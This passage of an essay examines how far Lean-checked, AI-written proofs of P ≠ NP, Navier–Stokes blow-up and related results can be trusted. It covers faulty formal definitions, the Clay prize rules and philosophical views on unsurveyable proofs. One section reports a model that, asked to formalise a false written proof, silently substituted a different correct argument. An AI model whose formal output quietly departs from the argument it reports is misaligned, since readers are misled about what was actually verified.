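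If the controls succeed, we can conclude that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and rules, which are slightly stronger than ZFC. Hales explains that we can translate Lean's kind of logic into ZFC if we add *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sets so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. A Lean proof of P ≠ NP would therefore give a proof from ZFC plus the assumption that these cardinals exist. Few mathematicians would doubt the result for this reason, but a purist could ask whether the proof needs the extra assumption.

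A proof checker certifies only that the formal proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the intended one. It doesn't certify an accompanying paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's written proof on the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to its Lean proof, so the success of one doesn't certify the other.

An accepted proof would also change how we use the barriers to P versus NP. From a formal proof of the correct statement, we could infer that some step fails with an oracle, rather than doubting the proof until someone names that step. If experts translated the whole argument to machines with oracles and every step still worked, that would reveal a fault in the checker, the axioms or the formal statement, even if every kernel had accepted the proof.

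## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A Lean proof of P ≠ NP could pass every check in the previous section, but someone would still have to compare the formal statement with what mathematicians mean by "P ≠ NP", because a valid proof of a different statement doesn't settle P versus NP. If the proof comes with a paper, someone also has to compare the paper's argument with the formal one, because Lean doesn't check the paper. A mistake in the formal statement is more serious than a mismatch between the arguments, because it can make the statement easy to prove.

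P versus NP is an exact question about Turing machines, as Aaronson explains in *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?* Not every prize problem is so precise. In *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems* (Joseph, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Kevin Buzzard recalled understanding from a talk by Thomas Hales that the Yang–Mills problem isn't defined well enough to formalise.

### Two definitions that make the question trivial

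A decision problem is in P if there are a program M and a number k such that, for every input w, M answers correctly within |w|ᵏ + k steps. We choose k once, and it has to work for all inputs. A definition with the order reversed looks almost the same:

there is a program M such that, for every input w, there is a number k for which M answers correctly within |w|ᵏ + k steps.

Now k may depend on w. If M needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps on one input, we can choose k = 2¹⁰⁰ for that input and a larger k for the next. Any program that always stops with the right answer meets this condition, so "P" contains every *decidable* problem, meaning every problem that some program solves in finite time, however long.

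Exhaustive search solves every problem in NP, so all of NP falls into this "P". Definitions of NP usually reuse the definition of polynomial time for the checking procedure. If ours does, and it limits the length of certificates correctly, "NP" also consists of exactly the decidable problems, and "P = NP" has a short proof. If only the definition of P has the fault, "P" contains problems outside NP, and we can prove "P ≠ NP".

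Data Skeptic's *The Formal Statement of P not equal to NP* correctly quantifies over the input last, after the machine and the polynomial.

The other classic fault is a definition of NP that sets no limit on the length of certificates and measures the checker's running time by the length of the input and certificate together. Under this definition, the halting problem belongs to "NP". If a program stops after T steps, a row of T marks is a certificate for it. The checker runs the program for T steps and accepts if it stops, which takes time polynomial in the combined length. If the program never stops, the checker rejects every row of marks. No algorithm solves the halting problem, so it is not in P, and "P ≠ NP" follows at once.

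A program of 100 symbols might run for 10³⁰ steps, and its certificate would then have 10³⁰ marks. If the correct definition limited certificates to n⁵ symbols, where n is the length of the input, this one could have at most 10¹⁰. We can repair the definition by limiting the certificate's length or by measuring the checker's time against the input's length alone. The second repair works because a machine can't read more symbols than it has steps.

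### Faults in real formal statements

Lean users made a similar mistake when they tried to write the statement down in a forum discussion, *Formalise the proposition P ≠NP* (Mr Proof, 2024). Daniel Weber noticed that a draft by Bolton Bailey counted the certificate as part of the input's length, and Bailey's next version limited the certificate's length. That version stated that P ≠ NP for every type of input, but another user pointed out that this is false for a type with finitely many members, because a program can store all the answers in a table.

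The revised draft has another, less obvious fault. It allows certificates to be objects of any type, with any encoding. For any problem L, we can therefore define the certificates to be exactly the yes-inputs of L and have the checker accept if the certificate equals the input. The certificate is short and the comparison is fast. Each yes-input is its own certificate, and no-inputs have none, so every problem belongs to this "NP", including the halting problem. Requiring certificates to be plain strings prevents this, because the checker then has to reject the bad ones.

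*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements, had a fault with the same effect. A review found that its version of NP contained every problem, and its maintainers fixed the encoding of certificates in September 2026. Certificates are now strings over a finite alphabet.

An earlier version of the collection's Navier–Stokes statement was also badly wrong, because neither of its two alternatives could be true. The first, that smooth solutions always exist, required a real number to equal infinity. The second, that some solution breaks down, required that no smooth solution last beyond a certain time. The definition made this impossible by allowing a "solution" on an empty region of space, where every equation holds because there are no points to check. Mirek Olšák disproved both alternatives in a few lines of Lean (*Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, Freeman, 2026).

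The empty region was possible because the statement gave the region only as a *default value*, which anyone can override. Kim Morrison had warned about default values in Joseph's discussion ten months earlier. She also objected that the collection left properties such as "smooth" as blanks, which an author could fill with any statement, even 1 + 1 = 3. The collection's version of the Hodge conjecture was vacuously true, because its definition of the geometric objects involved accidentally ensured that none of them had any points.

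Jason Rute wrote in Freeman's discussion that he wasn't worried about such tricks in a proof of a Millennium problem, because Lean users would examine the proof at once. He worried more about small theorems that nobody examines. He seems right about P versus NP, though several of these faults remained for months in statements of famous problems.

### A correct statement and how to audit one

Bailey contributed a formal version of P ≠ NP to Google DeepMind's *Conjectures in Complexity Theory* in November 2025. In this version, inputs and certificates are strings of 0s and 1s. A problem is in P if one Turing machine answers correctly on every input x within p(|x|) steps, for some fixed polynomial p. It is in NP if there is one polynomial-time checking machine and one polynomial p such that, for every x, the answer is yes exactly when the machine accepts x with some certificate of length at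 most p(|x|). The formal statement is that these two classes are not equal.

The same file states some theorems that any correct definitions should satisfy, such as that P is contained in NP and that swapping the yes and no answers of a problem in P gives another problem in P. These checks are useful, but they would not reveal either of the faulty definitions above, because both theorems remain true if "P" contains every decidable problem or "NP" contains the halting problem. To detect a class that is too large, we need theorems that limit what it contains.

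| What to check | What happens otherwise | A theorem to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The polynomial comes before the input | Every decidable problem is in "P" | Some problem solvable in exponential time is not in P |
| The input's length limits the certificate's length | The halting problem is in "NP" | Every problem in NP has an algorithm that takes at most 2^(nᵏ) steps, with k fixed in advance |
| Certificates are plain strings | Every problem is in "NP" | The same theorem |
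| Machines have finite programs and do a limited amount of work per step | A single step could solve 3-SAT | No machine solves the halting problem |
| Inputs include strings of every length | P = NP, with a table of answers | P contains infinitely many problems |
| The theorem names one answer | "P = NP or P ≠ NP" is true by logic alone | None, so someone has to read it |

A more demanding test is to prove the Cook–Levin theorem from the same definitions. Formal proofs already exist, including one by Frank Balbach in the proof assistant Isabelle and one by Senellart and Gnatenko in Lean. A participant in Mr Proof's discussion recommended Balbach's proof. An AI system that can prove P ≠ NP should have no difficulty proving these much easier theorems.

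A shorter formal statement is easier to read but may rely on a result that Lean hasn't checked. One participant in the same discussion wrote a version that avoids Turing machines and fits on a page. It states that no polynomial-time function can determine, for all natural numbers a, b and c, whether ax² + by = c has a solution in natural numbers. This is equivalent to P ≠ NP because the problem is NP-complete, but the Lean file doesn't prove the NP-completeness, which is a theorem from the literature.

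Added axioms can leave a similar gap. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* advertises a machine-verified proof of P ≠ NP with no "sorry" but two axioms, which its description calls classical results with published proofs. Even if both published results are correct, Lean hasn't checked that the axioms state them correctly, and a false axiom can make any statement provable. At best, the code proves that P ≠ NP follows from the two axioms.

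It also helps to agree on the formal statement before anyone has a proof. Rute (2025) recommends writing challenge files, like the one for the Riemann hypothesis, for many open problems. Whoever writes a proof then can't adjust the statement to suit the argument. Rute adds that the challenge file may contain a mistake, so experts should audit the one for P versus NP while nobody has an interest in the result.

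### Why complexity theory is laborious to formalise

In June 2026, Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that he couldn't get any AI to give him a full Lean proof that P is closed under complement, meaning that swapping a problem's yes and no answers keeps it in P. The proof on paper takes one sentence, since we only have to reverse the program's answer.

He explained the difficulty in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) with a theorem by Clemens Lautemann about *BPP*, the class of problems that polynomial-time programs can solve using random choices, with a small chance of error. Suppose that on an input x of length n, a program uses m = nᵏ random bits and errs with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. Let A(x, r) mean that it accepts x when its random bits are r. Lautemann's proof shows that x is a yes-input exactly when there are strings z₁, …, zₘ such that, for every string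 y,

A(x, z₁ ⊕ y) or A(x, z₂ ⊕ y) or … or A(x, zₘ ⊕ y).

All these strings have m bits, and ⊕ (XOR) compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ.

If x is a yes-input, we choose the z's at random. For any one y, all m tests fail with probability at most 2^(−nm). There are only 2ᵐ strings y, so for n > 1 some choice of z's makes at least one test succeed for every y. If x is a no-input, each test succeeds for at most a 2⁻ⁿ share of the strings y, so at least one test succeeds for at most an m × 2⁻ⁿ share. If this share is less than 1, some y fails every test. But with m = n², m × 2⁻ⁿ is at least 1 when n is 2, 3 or 4. A paper can ignore such short inputs, but a Lean proof has to handle them separately.

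According to Fortnow, Claude can formalise this probability argument fairly easily. The hard part is proving that a machine can evaluate the long "or" in polynomial time, a step so obvious that he didn't mention it when he wrote up the proof in 2025. With Turing machines, we would have to describe one that carries out every XOR, runs A on each result and combines the answers, and then prove a limit on its number of steps.

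Some people suggest using Alan Cobham's definition of polynomial time, which doesn't mention machines. It builds a class of functions from a few simple ones, such as 2x and 2x + 1, which append a 0 or a 1 to a binary number. We can combine functions, or define a new one by recursion over the bits of an input, provided some function already in the class limits the size of the result.

But even XOR is awkward to define this way. The recursion removes bits from only one number, while XOR needs matching bits from two. Fortnow therefore defines four helper functions, such as one that extracts the last bit, and runs the recursion on a third number that serves only as a counter. For 6 and 3, which are 110 and 11 in binary, the counter has (3 + 1) × (2 + 1) + 1 = 13 bits. The recursion produces ten 0s followed by 101, which is 5, the correct answer. A proof of P ≠ NP based on Cobham's definition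 would also need a theorem that this definition is equivalent to the one based on Turing machines.

After Fortnow had drafted the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof that L = RL = BPL, and he added that readers might as well ignore what he had written. L is the class of problems that programs can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. RL and BPL also let these programs make random choices and sometimes err, though RL allows errors only when the correct answer is yes. The theorem shows that random choices don't let such programs solve more problems. Formalising it also requires defining machines and limits on their resources, so this kind of work is laborious but now within AI's reach, though people still have to audit the definitions.

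### What the Navier–Stokes theorem states

The Navier–Stokes problem shows how to compare a formal theorem with an official question. The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, a fluid that starts out smooth stays smooth forever if there is no external force. In C and D, some smooth initial flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown. A and C concern ordinary infinite space, while B and D concern a space that repeats periodically. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D, which GPT-6 Astra had formalised in Lean in 17 hours.

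The main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* states that for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force, equal to zero outside a bounded region of space and time, that drives a fluid from rest to unbounded speed as time approaches 1. The fluid's kinetic energy stays bounded throughout. Consequently, no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time under this force.

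We can make any flow satisfy the equations by defining the force as whatever is left over, but when the speed becomes infinite, that force normally does too. OpenAI's construction adds small oscillations to a shrinking vortex so that the infinite terms cancel, leaving a force that stays smooth through time 1. Scientific American reported that this approach, called "forcing", goes back to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It is unrelated to the set theory technique of the same name.

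We can compare the theorem with Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, a separate formal version of the four statements. Statement C requires an initial flow that is smooth, incompressible and quickly decaying, and a fluid at rest is all three. The force and all its derivatives must decay faster than any power of distance and time, as they do for a smooth force that vanishes outside a bounded region. Like the theorem, statement C excludes only solutions with bounded energy. The flow stays within a bounded region, so we can repeat it periodically to get statement D. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository with the Lean code, proves both statements.

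The theorem therefore answers the official question, but it doesn't settle whether a fluid can blow up without an external force. Statement A could still be true, because C is not the negation of A. If A is false, C follows with zero force, so "A or C" can be proved without any fluid dynamics. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* lists the alternatives separately for this reason. Even the official text needed a correction to require that the pressure also repeat in the periodic case.

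### When the paper and the formal proof differ

Bastounis and colleagues object that the Lean proof doesn't follow the written one, though they don't dispute this theorem. They begin with a much simpler example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this fact and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The false proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof.

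The model had succeeded by the usual standard, under which an AI system revises its Lean code until it compiles. The system doesn't have to preserve the written argument, and must replace it if it is wrong.

One of their examples from OpenAI's paper concerns an equation on a torus, a square with opposite edges joined. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of a given function F. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it is weaker.

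Given an earlier estimate in the paper, the paper's bound is correct, and the Lean proof uses one more derivative than it needs. We can check this by splitting F into waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of its waves falls at least as fast as |k|^(−m−4). By the earlier estimate, solving the equation multiplies a wave by at most a constant times |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by about |k|ᵐ. The terms in the sum therefore fall at least as fast as |k|⁻³. The number of frequencies of size about r is proportional to r, so together they contribute at most about r⁻², and the sum over all r is finite. Since F is smooth, it has enough derivatives for either version.

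Their other example comes from the part of the proof that rules out a second, smooth solution under the same force. The written proof bounds a pressure term using a published theorem about certain operators. The Lean proof uses an easier theorem and gets a different bound, which also depends on how quickly the difference between the two solutions varies in space. The two bounds are hard to compare, so the Lean proof provides no support for this step of the paper. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct.

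They concede that the theorem is true whatever flaws the paper has, writing that the Lean code shows "that the theorem is correct". But mathematicians also use a paper's lemmas and methods, and someone who cites the m + 4 bound can't use the Lean code to support it. With a proof of P ≠ NP, readers would want to know which step avoids the known barriers, and a paper whose argument differs from the Lean proof might point them to the wrong step. Anyone who relies on the formal check should therefore cite a lemma in the form that Lean accepted, and the written proof still needs ordinary review.

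### Whether software can guarantee a faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate all mathematical writing faithfully. They imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark makes sense only if such an n exists. If the equation is x + y = n, for example, no such n exists, because x = n, y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so Lean takes n = 0 and r = 1, and accepts the remark because both sides equal 4.

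A faithful translator would have to reject this text, so it would need to determine whether n exists. Hilbert's tenth problem asked for a method to decide whether such equations have solutions. Work on that problem implies that no algorithm can always determine whether n exists, even with an oracle for the halting problem.

This rules out a translator that handles every possible text correctly, but we may still be able to translate a particular text faithfully, just as we can prove that many programs halt although no algorithm solves the halting problem. A translator could also require a proof that n exists and report failure if it doesn't find one. It would leave some meaningful texts untranslated but avoid this mistake.

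Experience with current systems is a stronger reason for concern. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. According to its paper, the translation covered 56% of the target statements in one of the books. A Lean user who went through the translations couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked whether they were faithful, but mainly with other AI systems. A formal statement of P ≠ NP is much easier to audit than a textbook, because a specialist can read its few definitions line by line.

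## What human readers add when a machine has written the proof

If Lean accepted a proof of P ≠ NP and experts agreed that the formal statement was right, we would know that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but we might have no idea why. Complexity theorists were in a similar position twice in October 2026. They needed weeks to follow OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games theorem, while simpler versions of the new 3-SAT algorithm appeared within two days.

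### The Unique Games theorem

In 2002 Subhash Khot made a conjecture about systems of equations that each fix the difference between two variables. We calculate *modulo* a number p, which means that we keep only the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 5, for example, we might have

x − y = 1
y − z = 2
z − x = 2

If we set x = 0, the first equation gives y = 4 and the second gives z = 2, which also satisfies the third. When all the equations can be true at once, following the links like this always finds a solution. But if 1% of the equations are wrong, a chain of 100 links contains one wrong equation on average, and every value after it is wrong.

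Under Khot's *Unique Games Conjecture*, such errors make the problem so hard that, for a large enough p, finding an assignment that satisfies even 1% of the equations is *NP-hard* when some assignment satisfies 99%. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one would prove P = NP. (Random values satisfy one equation in p, so p has to be more than 100.) The conjecture matters because it implies limits on how well fast algorithms can approximate other problems. For example, the Max Cut problem is to split a network into two groups with as many friendships as possible between them. A known fast algorithm always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard.

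OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026. It is a reduction from 3-SAT, so it holds whether or not P = NP. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which looks for reusable methods in OpenAI's October papers, the Lean version has 475 files and proves the full statement. It also proves several large theorems from scratch, including the PCP theorem, by which we can rewrite certificates so that a checker who reads only a few bits at random will probably catch a false one.

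The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had been working towards a proof since about 2009. On the night of the release she sent her first impressions to her husband, Scott Aaronson, who quoted them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the paper "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She said it mentioned earlier work without discussing why that work applied despite known impossibility results, and its citations were often irrelevant. She found it impossible to read without AI help. To find out what the central construction guarantees for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, she asked GPT-6 Astra, which combined claims from all over the paper into an answer. Aaronson was "pretty sure" that the proof was right because it had a Lean certificate, although apparently no human had understood the proof yet.

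By the end of the month, Moshkovitz had studied the proof closely with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer, other colleagues and Astra. Aaronson (2026) thought she probably understood it as well as anyone. She gave two talks on it in Berkeley and announced another in Austin for 4 November, titled "The Unique Games Conjecture – Proved (!!?)". In her abstract, she offers other theorists a "mental map" of the proof and identifies the innovation as a new code she calls "Hadamard with a noise test".

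A *code* in this sense writes a short message with so much repetition that reading a few places in a text can reveal that it encodes no message. The ordinary Hadamard code lists, for every set of positions in the message, whether the bits there have an odd or even sum. For the message 101, it looks like this, with 1 for odd.

| Positions | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
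| Entry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A noise test changes the set of positions slightly and compares the two entries. Adding position 2 to a set never alters the entry here, because the second bit is 0, but adding position 3 always does. The test needs changes that rarely alter the entries of an honest encoding but still expose a dishonest one. *What the Machine Invented* reports that OpenAI's proof identifies changes of this kind, so it can use an existing theorem by Khot, Minzer and Muli Safra without modification. Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer had proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose in 2018, but couldn't fit them into the rest of a proof.

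None of this was needed to prove the theorem, but it shows other researchers which idea is new and which parts they might use elsewhere. Moshkovitz's abstract mentions two such parts: a simple quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one, and a bound on probabilities that uses harmonic numbers.

William Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the paper and got one. But Lean has checked neither OpenAI's paper nor Claude's rewrite, and even a clear exposition can introduce a mistake that isn't in the formal proof.

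How a company releases a proof also affects who does this work. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Minzer began receiving messages about the rumoured proof on 11 September, almost four weeks before its release, and that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. When an Anthropic model found the new 3SUM algorithm, the company instead paid Virginia Williams and Josh Alman to write it up and announce it. Aaronson sees drawbacks in both approaches. He thinks OpenAI's starts a race to do work that may be thankless and barely credited, while Anthropic's lets a private company choose which mathematicians explain its results.

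### The 3-SAT algorithm

OpenAI announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October, also with a Lean proof. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that aimed for simplicity instead of the best running time. A weaker bound also refutes the hypothesis, so a reader who wants only that result can skip whatever OpenAI's paper does to get a better one. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's version.

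O'Donnell also passed on a consequence that Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed. If a Turing machine with several tapes can check a problem's certificates in T steps, we can solve the problem without a certificate in

2^O(T (log log T)³ / √(log T))

steps. For large T this beats trying all certificates, which can take about 2ᵀ steps. The consequence isn't automatic, because the shortest Cook–Levin formula for such a machine has length about T log T, and we saw that an extra logarithmic factor is enough to lose the speedup. It also doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem. Just reading the distances between n cities takes about n² steps, so T is at least that large, while the best known algorithms already take only about 2ⁿ steps.

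Stefan Szeider read the paper to find out when the algorithm starts to beat exhaustive search, which the paper doesn't specify. He calculated from its parameters that the main version gains nothing over trying all assignments until a formula has at least 2^(10^10) variables. The faster version, in an appendix, only lowers this threshold to the 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ mentioned earlier. He also compared the formal statement with the intended theorem and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. Lean could not have supplied either finding, because nobody had stated the first as a theorem and the second requires knowing the intended theorem.

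The formal review was slower. OpenAI arranged for Russell Impagliazzo, Mohan Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study the proof. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis, so they were well placed to spot a misunderstanding of it. Their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* (TCS is theoretical computer science) announces a review of the "claimed refutation" and invites colleagues to take part, but gives no verdict. Other readers didn't wait for one. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast".

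This seems reasonable, because Lean had accepted the proof, two experts had rebuilt the argument in a simpler form, and Anthropic had a proof of its own. A simpler version is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the machine's text, so O'Donnell's argument could still be correct if OpenAI's paper turned out to contain a false lemma. A month later, as Cook reported, there was also an elementary refutation.

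Anthropic's paper appeared on the preprint site Hexagon on 27 October. The site labels the text as primarily AI-generated and adds "Human understanding: some parts". Labels like this are a good idea because they separate how much people have understood from whether the theorem is true.

### What the Clay Institute requires

Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a proof of either P ≠ NP or P = NP could win the million-dollar prize, but a Lean certificate alone would not be enough.

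- A qualifying outlet has published the solution. Normally this means a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, with a named editorial board and a process that ensures review by appropriate experts.
- At least two years have passed since publication, and the solution has survived rigorous examination during that time.
- Mathematicians around the world generally accept it. As evidence, the institute may consider articles and books by independent researchers, conferences and awards.
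- It answers the question in the official description of the problem.

If the institute then decides that the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. The institute doesn't accept direct submissions because it expects a plausible solution to be "effectively unmissable".

Releasing a repository of Lean code doesn't start the two-year wait, because the repository is not a refereed publication. The institute can relax its requirements for the outlet if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. The rules don't similarly allow it to waive general acceptance.

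The Clay Mathematics Institute published its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) on 4 December 2026, two weeks after Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The update calls the announcement of a formally verified proof a moment of enormous historic significance, but says the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute concedes that formal verification was far less developed when it wrote its rules. It maintains that the principles behind them, which concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, still apply.

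The institute can award its prize for understanding as well as truth, and its slow procedure doesn't hinder anyone who wants to use the theorem in the meantime. But the absence of a prize is little evidence about whether a machine proof is correct, because even a flawless proof of P ≠ NP published in January 2027 could not win before January 2029.

Gasarch asks whether he would get the million dollars if he had an AI system prove P ≠ NP, rewrote its proof so that people could read it, and honestly described his contribution as mostly exposition. The answer isn't clear from the rules. They allow the institute to recognise earlier insights on which a solution depends, but mention only persons as prize recipients.

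### Whether somebody has to survey a proof

Philosophers argued about unreadable proofs long before 2026, mainly because of the *four-colour theorem*. It states that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any flat map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with more than a thousand hours of computer time.

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one. This map can't contain a country with exactly three neighbours. If it did, we could shrink that country to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. The three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one free, so four colours would be enough. Appel and Haken listed nearly 1,500 more complicated arrangements and showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer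 to confirm that it can't contain any.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked what kind of knowledge this gives us. We can set out his argument as follows.

1. Mathematical knowledge in the traditional sense rests on a proof that a mathematician can *survey*, which means going through all of it and confirming it by thought alone.
2. Nobody has surveyed the proof of the four-colour theorem, because the computer's part is too long.
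3. Our reason to believe the computer's part is evidence that the machine and its program are reliable, which is the kind of evidence that supports an experiment.
4. Therefore we don't know the four-colour theorem in the traditional sense.

Tymoczko thought that mathematicians who accepted the theorem had changed what they meant by a proof and had let experiments into mathematics, though he did not doubt the theorem himself. He imagined mathematicians on Mars who have a genius called Simon among them. At first Simon gives proofs that the others can follow. Later his results become too hard for them, and they begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification in their papers. Tymoczko saw an appeal to a computer as the same kind of appeal to authority, except that we have better evidence that the computer is reliable.

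If a model declared P ≠ NP and offered nothing anyone could check, believing it would be very close to Tymoczko's "Simon says". A Lean proof differs because anyone can repeat the check, inspect the checker or write their own. Tymoczko could rightly reply that a repeated experiment is still an experiment, but that affects only how we classify the knowledge. A well-repeated experiment can justify a great deal of confidence.

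The premise about surveying also excludes much ordinary mathematics. Fortnow admits in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, even after seeing its authors lecture on it. He writes that sometimes you have to trust the authors and others who have hopefully read the paper. Such cases don't refute Tymoczko's premise about the community as a whole, because somebody has surveyed the proof. But they do show that most individual mathematicians already believe theorems on the word of others.

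In the 1990s, Tyler Burge developed a reply based on this kind of reliance. He argued that we are entitled to accept what an intelligible source presents as true, without first collecting evidence that the source is reliable, unless we have a stronger reason not to. He compared this with memory. At line 40 of a proof, a mathematician relies on remembering line 3 correctly. Memory can fail, but nobody adds "my memory works" to the premises of the proof or calls the result an experiment. Burge held that other people and computers can play the same role. If the machine works, it gives us access to the proof, but facts about its hardware don't become part of the justification. He therefore rejected the inference from the third premise to the conclusion.

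Burge's reply works better for a Lean check than for a model's own claim. The entitlement disappears when there is a reason for doubt, and there are several reasons to doubt a model's claim. Models write false proofs fluently, and all past claims to have settled P versus NP have either failed or gone unconfirmed. Lean has had bugs too, but we can deal with that doubt by running several kernels. Whether the resulting knowledge counts as traditional depends on who is right about memory and machines. On either view, it is better to repeat the check than to rely on the announcement.

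### Proof as a social process

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a different objection to machine-checked proofs, also in 1979. They were arguing against the hope that formal proofs would show programs to be free of errors. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues have read its proof, explained it to each other, simplified it, generalised it and used it in other work, which is likely to expose any error, rather than because the proof is a flawless chain of logic. They thought formal proofs of programs were too long and dull for anyone to treat this way, so these proofs would never earn the same trust.

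The 3-SAT result went through exactly the process they described, but much faster than usual. An earlier example was the public review of Vinay Deolalikar's paper in 2010, which found serious flaws. Their prediction about formal proofs has held up less well. The Riemann proof was too long for anyone to read, but dozens of people rebuilt it, compared its formal statement with the standard one and tried different kernels. In this social process, people examined the checker and the statement instead of the argument. This makes sense because one well-tested checker can check thousands of proofs, whereas a careful reading of one proof does little to help verify the next.

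Human readers had already reached their limit with Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the density of a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Hales announced the proof in 1998, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 300 pages of text and a large body of computer code and data. The referees stopped after about four years, when they were 99% certain of the proof. The editor told Hales that they couldn't certify it, and wouldn't be able to later either, because they had run out of energy.

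The journal published the paper anyway. Hales had meanwhile started a project to produce a formal proof, which he and more than twenty collaborators finished in 2014. Along the way they reorganised the argument and published corrections to the original. The corrections didn't invalidate the proof, but they show that twelve willing experts can miss mistakes in four years of work. The four-colour theorem had a similar history. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check Appel and Haken's proof in the 1990s, soon gave up, and found a simpler one with 633 arrangements. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof based on theirs in 2005. Nobody has yet found a proof that people can check without a computer.

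### Believing a theorem and grasping why it is true

In a 1994 essay on proof and progress, the geometer William Thurston discussed the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. He thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. In his view, people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true. For Thurston, the aim of mathematics was to advance human understanding, and proofs were one way of doing so.

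A small example shows the difference. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. To prove it, we can check that 1 = 1² and that adding the next odd number takes us from one square to the next:

n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)².

Lean accepts this proof at once, and it leaves no doubt that the theorem is true. A picture shows why the odd numbers appear. If we draw n² as a square of dots, we can make it one dot wider and one dot taller by adding n dots along one side, n along another and one in the corner, which is 2n + 1. The picture doesn't make the theorem more certain, but it helps us guess what happens with cubes, where the extra layer has 3n² + 3n + 1 dots.

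Checking every step doesn't guarantee this kind of understanding. When Fortnow started graduate school in 1985, his adviser Michael Sipser asked him to read Håstad's handwritten manuscript on the *switching lemma*, the main tool for proving that polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers can't compute parity. After many hours, Fortnow felt he had checked every step. But when he presented the proof, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and Fortnow "had nothing". He only really understood the lemma years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

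Fortnow had surveyed the proof in Tymoczko's sense and still didn't grasp why the lemma was true. His story also shows that unreadable proofs existed before AI. Human authors often write badly, especially in early versions, and better proofs tend to follow. He thinks readers now have an advantage he lacked in 1985, because they can ask an AI system to help them with a difficult step.

Understanding a proof of P ≠ NP would have practical value. The theorem alone means only that each fast program fails on some formula. Banks and governments would want to know whether the proof extends to the problems behind their encryption, and complexity theorists would want to know which step avoids the barriers and whether it proves other lower bounds. A Lean certificate for the theorem would leave these questions open. Someone has to find the proof's key idea and work out what else it can be used to prove.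 An AI system might do that too, but its explanation would need checking like any other natural-language text.

Thurston also described how a field can suffer when results arrive faster than explanations. Early in his career he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a dense style. Within a few years people were leaving the subject, partly because they heard that he was solving its remaining problems. OpenAI's release of hundreds of results in one day could have the same effect on a much larger scale. According to Gasarch, the company has promised $5 million to a Simons Foundation initiative that helps mathematicians examine and understand AI results. However, incentives may still favour speed. Computational Complexity noted in September that authors had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before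 writing it up so that others can follow it.

### Whether a Lean proof still needs referees

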